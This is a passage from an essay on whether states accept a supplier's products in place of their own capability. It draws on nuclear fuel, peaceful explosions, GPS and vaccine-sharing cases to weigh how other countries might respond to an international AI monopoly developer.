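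Some countries with nuclear ambitions would not accept the terms. India never signed the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device and called the explosion peaceful. According to IDSA's *Why underground nuclear tests can no longer be peaceful*, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India two years later because it believed India had used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. Brazil also claimed a right to develop peaceful nuclear explosives itself, and didn't join the NPT until 1998.

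Most countries did sign, although Article V was surely a minor reason. They wanted to keep the bomb from their neighbours, and many had a powerful ally to protect them. So their signing doesn't show that a promise of future products can win a large concession. Such a promise may also be worth little, since the members never concluded the special agreements needed to carry out this one. They lost nothing only because the technology turned out to be useless to them. If it had become valuable, they would have had to start negotiating after giving up the right to develop it.

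### Reactor fuel without enrichment

Reactor fuel is a closer match for output-only sharing. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb usually needs about 90%. *Enrichment* raises the percentage, normally by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The same plant can make fuel or bomb material, so a country that can enrich uranium has a much more dangerous capability than one that only buys fuel.

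Thirty-one countries have nuclear power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. Fewer than half enrich uranium. The rest buy enriched fuel from abroad or, in a few cases, use reactors that run on natural uranium. Buying usually makes sense because an enrichment plant is expensive and several companies compete to supply the fuel.

Most of these countries have never formally given up the right to enrich. The United Arab Emirates gave it up in a 2009 agreement with the United States, along with *reprocessing*, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. These are the most dangerous steps in making fuel, and in return for giving them up the Emirates could buy American nuclear technology. It now has four large reactors, built by a South Korean company, and it spread its first uranium and enrichment contracts over six suppliers, including French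 and Russian companies. The agreement also lets the Emirates ask for new terms if the United States offers another Middle Eastern country a better deal.

Iran chose to enrich uranium itself. In the 1970s it invested in a French enrichment plant, but it fell out with France after the 1979 revolution and never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials often cite this as proof that they can't depend on foreigners. Their argument is less convincing because Russia has supplied fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station since it opened, and power reactors don't need uranium enriched to 60%. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the IAEA estimates Iran's stock at that level at about 440 kilograms. The dispute led to war in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* describes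 negotiators discussing what to do with the stockpile as part of a wider agreement, with Kazakhstan as one possible custodian.

Brazil has a stronger case that its supplier was unreliable. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new enrichment orders and made some existing contracts conditional, including those for Brazil's first reactor. The next year Brazil agreed to buy a whole set of nuclear technologies from West Germany. Its armed forces also ran a secret nuclear programme, in which the navy developed the centrifuges that Brazil uses today. But the navy also wanted nuclear-powered submarines, so it might have developed centrifuges even if Brazil had had a reliable supply of reactor fuel.

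### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA has tried to remove the excuse of unreliable supply. It keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan for member states that lose their normal supply. The idea dates from 2006, when the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative on condition that governments put up another $100 million. The reserve opened in October 2019. According to the IAEA, the United Arab Emirates was one of the donors, and the first $150 million should cover the reserve's costs until 2036.

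No country seems to have used the IAEA's fuel bank. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* cites the plant's operator as saying that no country had requested any of the uranium since the bank opened. In January 2026 the newspaper Kazakhstanskaya Pravda still described the store as full, with 60 containers.

An unused reserve isn't necessarily a failure, but the bank was supposed to make national enrichment look unnecessary, and Iran and Brazil have kept their plants. The bank holds only enough uranium for one full load of a standard large reactor. A state can draw on the bank only if it meets the agency's conditions and can't get fuel any other way. A government suspected of building a bomb is the most likely to lose its suppliers, but it would probably also fail the conditions, so the bank reassures states that other countries already trust.

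Besides this reserve, there is a Russian reserve at Angarsk, a British guarantee of enrichment services and an American stockpile, according to the blog Law in Action.

### GPS and its rivals

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), a group of satellites that broadcast precise time signals. A receiver calculates its position by comparing how long signals from several satellites take to arrive. Anyone in the world can use the civilian signals for free, and serving another user costs the United States nothing. The United States keeps control of the satellites and reserves a more secure signal for its armed forces and those of selected allies.

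Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, so that a position could be wrong by up to 100 metres. It then stopped, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't have the feature. Almost every country now uses GPS. Despite these reassuring steps, the European Union, China and India all went on to build their own systems. Russia already had one from the Cold War.

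European officials worried that airlines, ships and telephone networks were coming to depend on GPS, which a foreign military ran without guaranteeing service. They also wanted European companies to have a share of the market. The American government lobbied against the European system, Galileo, partly because its signals might interfere with military GPS, until the two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Galileo began its first services in 2016, and Europe has spent well over €10 billion on it despite never having lost access to GPS.

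China and India had more direct military reasons for building their own systems. A retired Chinese officer has said that China lost track of two missiles it fired near Taiwan in 1996, and that the military suspected the United States of interfering with GPS. According to Indian accounts, the United States refused to help with GPS data during the 1999 fighting with Pakistan at Kargil. Neither story is easy to confirm, but both countries would have been foolish to aim missiles with a signal that a possible opponent could alter. China completed its global system, BeiDou, in 2020. India built a smaller regional one, which has suffered from failing atomic clocks.

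When Britain left the European Union, it lost its right to Galileo's secure signal and began planning its own satellites. It dropped the plan in 2020, largely because of the cost. Britain had the engineers, a reason to feel excluded and a strong interest in security, but as a close American ally it could also rely on the secure GPS signal.

The duplication has been useful. Galileo's main services failed for about a week in July 2019, and most users hardly noticed because their receivers switched to GPS and the other systems. Ordinary phones now combine signals from all of them.

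### Influenza samples and COVID-19 vaccines

Poorer countries have objected most strongly over vaccines. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples for free to a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and manufacturers used the network's viruses to make vaccines. In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples of the virus. Its health minister had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford.

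Indonesia couldn't make such a vaccine in large quantities, but it had virus samples that the manufacturers needed, and its refusal to share them led to four years of negotiations. Under the framework that WHO members adopted in 2011, a vaccine company that uses the network's samples must accept at least two commitments from a list that includes donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, reserving at least 10% at affordable prices, and licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries. A company can therefore meet its obligations by supplying doses, without sharing its technology.

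The framework covers only pandemic influenza, so it didn't apply to COVID-19. COVAX, the main international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply. India, whose largest manufacturer was supposed to be a major supplier to COVAX, held back exports when its own epidemic worsened. Many donated doses arrived too close to their expiry date for clinics to use, and in December 2021 alone poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason. Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* quotes the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, as saying that too many countries had to wait while others got far more than they needed.

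In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and other intellectual property rights on COVID-19 products. Almost two years later, its members agreed on a narrower measure that covered only vaccine patents. It didn't require any company to teach others how to make a vaccine, and the lack of that knowledge was often a larger obstacle than patents. Moderna had promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but scientists at Afrigen in Cape Town still had to work out how to copy its vaccine from public information.

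Being able to make a vaccine didn't guarantee success either. Another South African company, Aspen, got a licence to produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and sell it under Aspen's own name, but by mid-2022 it had received no orders. Demand had fallen, and buyers could get vaccines elsewhere. A country that wants its own factory for the next emergency also has to pay for it between emergencies.

### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

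WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest part for an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex would settle how countries share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and what they get in return. Governments can't begin ratifying the agreement until the annex is finished. Under the agreement, manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic and reserve another 10% for WHO at cost. If they made 10 billion vaccine doses in a year, this would provide 2 billion, enough to give a billion people two doses each.

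Developing countries want more than this. Over 80 of them submitted draft contracts in December 2025, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026). They want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to others. African countries would also keep control of their pathogen data and release it only to companies that had signed a contract with WHO. The European Union prefers open databases, and its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has called the other side's approach "transactional".

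Indonesia now speaks for a group of developing countries in these talks. In September, it replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Pakistan said that voluntary contributions and goodwill could not replace a binding link between sharing pathogens and sharing benefits. In November, Indonesia added that countries didn't want to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

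It isn't clear that withholding pathogens would give these countries much bargaining power. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, and that it may be impossible to prove which source it used. He would impose the obligations when a company asks a government to authorise its product or tries to sell it, because governments have real power over companies at that point.

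The talks were still going on in November 2026. news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* counts nine rounds since July 2025 without an agreement. One open question, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, is whether the new system should leave out influenza. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target date, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that negotiators plan three more rounds before then. These governments all agree that vaccines are good and should be shared, but they have argued about the terms for well over a year.

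### Which states settle for the product

Most states took the product in every case except the explosions. The table also shows which states wanted more and whether recipients had to give up making the product themselves.

| Offer | Did recipients have to give up making their own? | What most states did | Who built their own or asked for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioisotopes | No | Applicants bought them | Britain, Canada and Norway built reactors |
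| Peaceful explosions | Yes, if they joined the NPT | Joined, but never requested one | India tested a device and Brazil stayed out until 1998 |
| Reactor fuel | Only under some agreements, such as the Emirates' | Those with reactors mostly bought it | Iran, Brazil and several others enrich uranium |
| GPS | No | Used it | The EU, China and India built systems |
| Vaccines | No | Took doses when they could get them | Over 80 developing countries want technology and licences |

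One explanation is that a state refuses to rely on a foreign product if it fears for its security, has lost its supply before, or can make the product itself. This fits India, China, Iran and Brazil quite well, but each part has exceptions.

Explaining states' choices by whether they could build their own is partly trivial. A country without rockets can't launch navigation satellites however much it resents GPS, so its use of GPS doesn't prove it is satisfied. The vaccine talks show that many countries that can't make a product still want the means to make it. They have accepted doses because they had no better option, and they ask for the technology whenever they get the chance. A monopoly developer could therefore have 150 apparently contented members, many of which would start their own AI programmes if these became cheap enough.

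Past cut-offs are hard to interpret because suppliers tend to cut off countries they already suspect. Canada stopped helping India after India tested a bomb. Iran had poor relations with its suppliers for many reasons, and its interest in enrichment may have come first. But Europe built Galileo after years of uninterrupted access to GPS, so the possibility of a cut-off can be enough to make a state build its own version.

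Security fears alone don't predict refusal very well. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment even though it lies across the Gulf from Iran, and South Korea, which borders a hostile nuclear power, runs more than twenty reactors on imported enriched uranium. Both countries have close security ties to the United States. South Korea has pressed for years for permission to enrich, so even an ally may accept the arrangement reluctantly.

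A state's trust in the supplier seems to matter more than its general level of fear. Britain relies on GPS for its defence, while China refuses to. If so, who sits on a monopoly developer's board could affect the big powers' decisions more than the quality of the developer's outputs. China would be no happier to depend on a US-controlled developer than it was to depend on American satellites.

Five well-known cases can't establish a rule, especially since historians remember disputes better than the many products that countries import without complaint. But some states held out more than once. India did so over nuclear explosions and satellite navigation, and Brazil over nuclear explosions and nuclear fuel. Both are large countries with capable scientists and a wish to be great powers, and an AI treaty would need their agreement.

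### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI outputs have a big advantage over fuel and vaccine doses because people can copy them without limit. Much of the anger over COVID-19 vaccines arose because a dose in Germany couldn't also go to Ghana. The developer would also find it hard to withhold a database from one state after giving it to 189 others, for much the same reason that Love thinks countries can't gain much by withholding a pathogen.

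This advantage has limits. GPS signals are also free and unlimited, but three powers still spent billions on replacing them because they worried about who controlled the satellites. Some AI outputs, such as finished medicines, forecasts and answers to individual requests, would run short or need constant renewal.

AI is also far more general than any of these products. When the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment, it gave up one step in making one kind of fuel, and it could still make electricity from gas and sunlight if its suppliers failed. A state that gives up advanced AI loses a tool that might improve almost everything its scientists, companies and armed forces do. Unlike a buyer of 90 tonnes of uranium, it also can't know exactly what it will get in exchange, because nobody can list the discoveries that an AI system will make in 2040. In this respect the offer would be more like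 Article V, except that AI has already produced things people want.

A holdout from an AI treaty would also do much more damage than a country that declined to rely on GPS. When Europe built Galileo, the rest of the world gained a second free navigation service. If a large country builds its own advanced AI, the monopoly ends, and others will want to follow. An AI treaty is closer to the nuclear cases, where a single country like Iran can cause decades of crisis even though almost everyone else complies.

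These cases differ from an AI monopoly most in the number of suppliers. Scientists who disliked American conditions could buy isotopes from Britain or Canada. The Emirates could sign contracts with six companies, and Galileo's users could fall back on GPS. Even under Article V, a state could have gone to any willing nuclear power. It is much easier for a state to accept a product without the means to make it when someone else also sells it, and an AI monopoly would deliberately rule out other suppliers.

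The developer could imitate competition by running its models at sites in several countries, each required to answer requests that another refused. A state that had quarrelled with one host government could then use a site in another country. But every site would need a copy of the model weights, so thieves would have more places to steal them from, and a host government could seize its copy and become a second developer.
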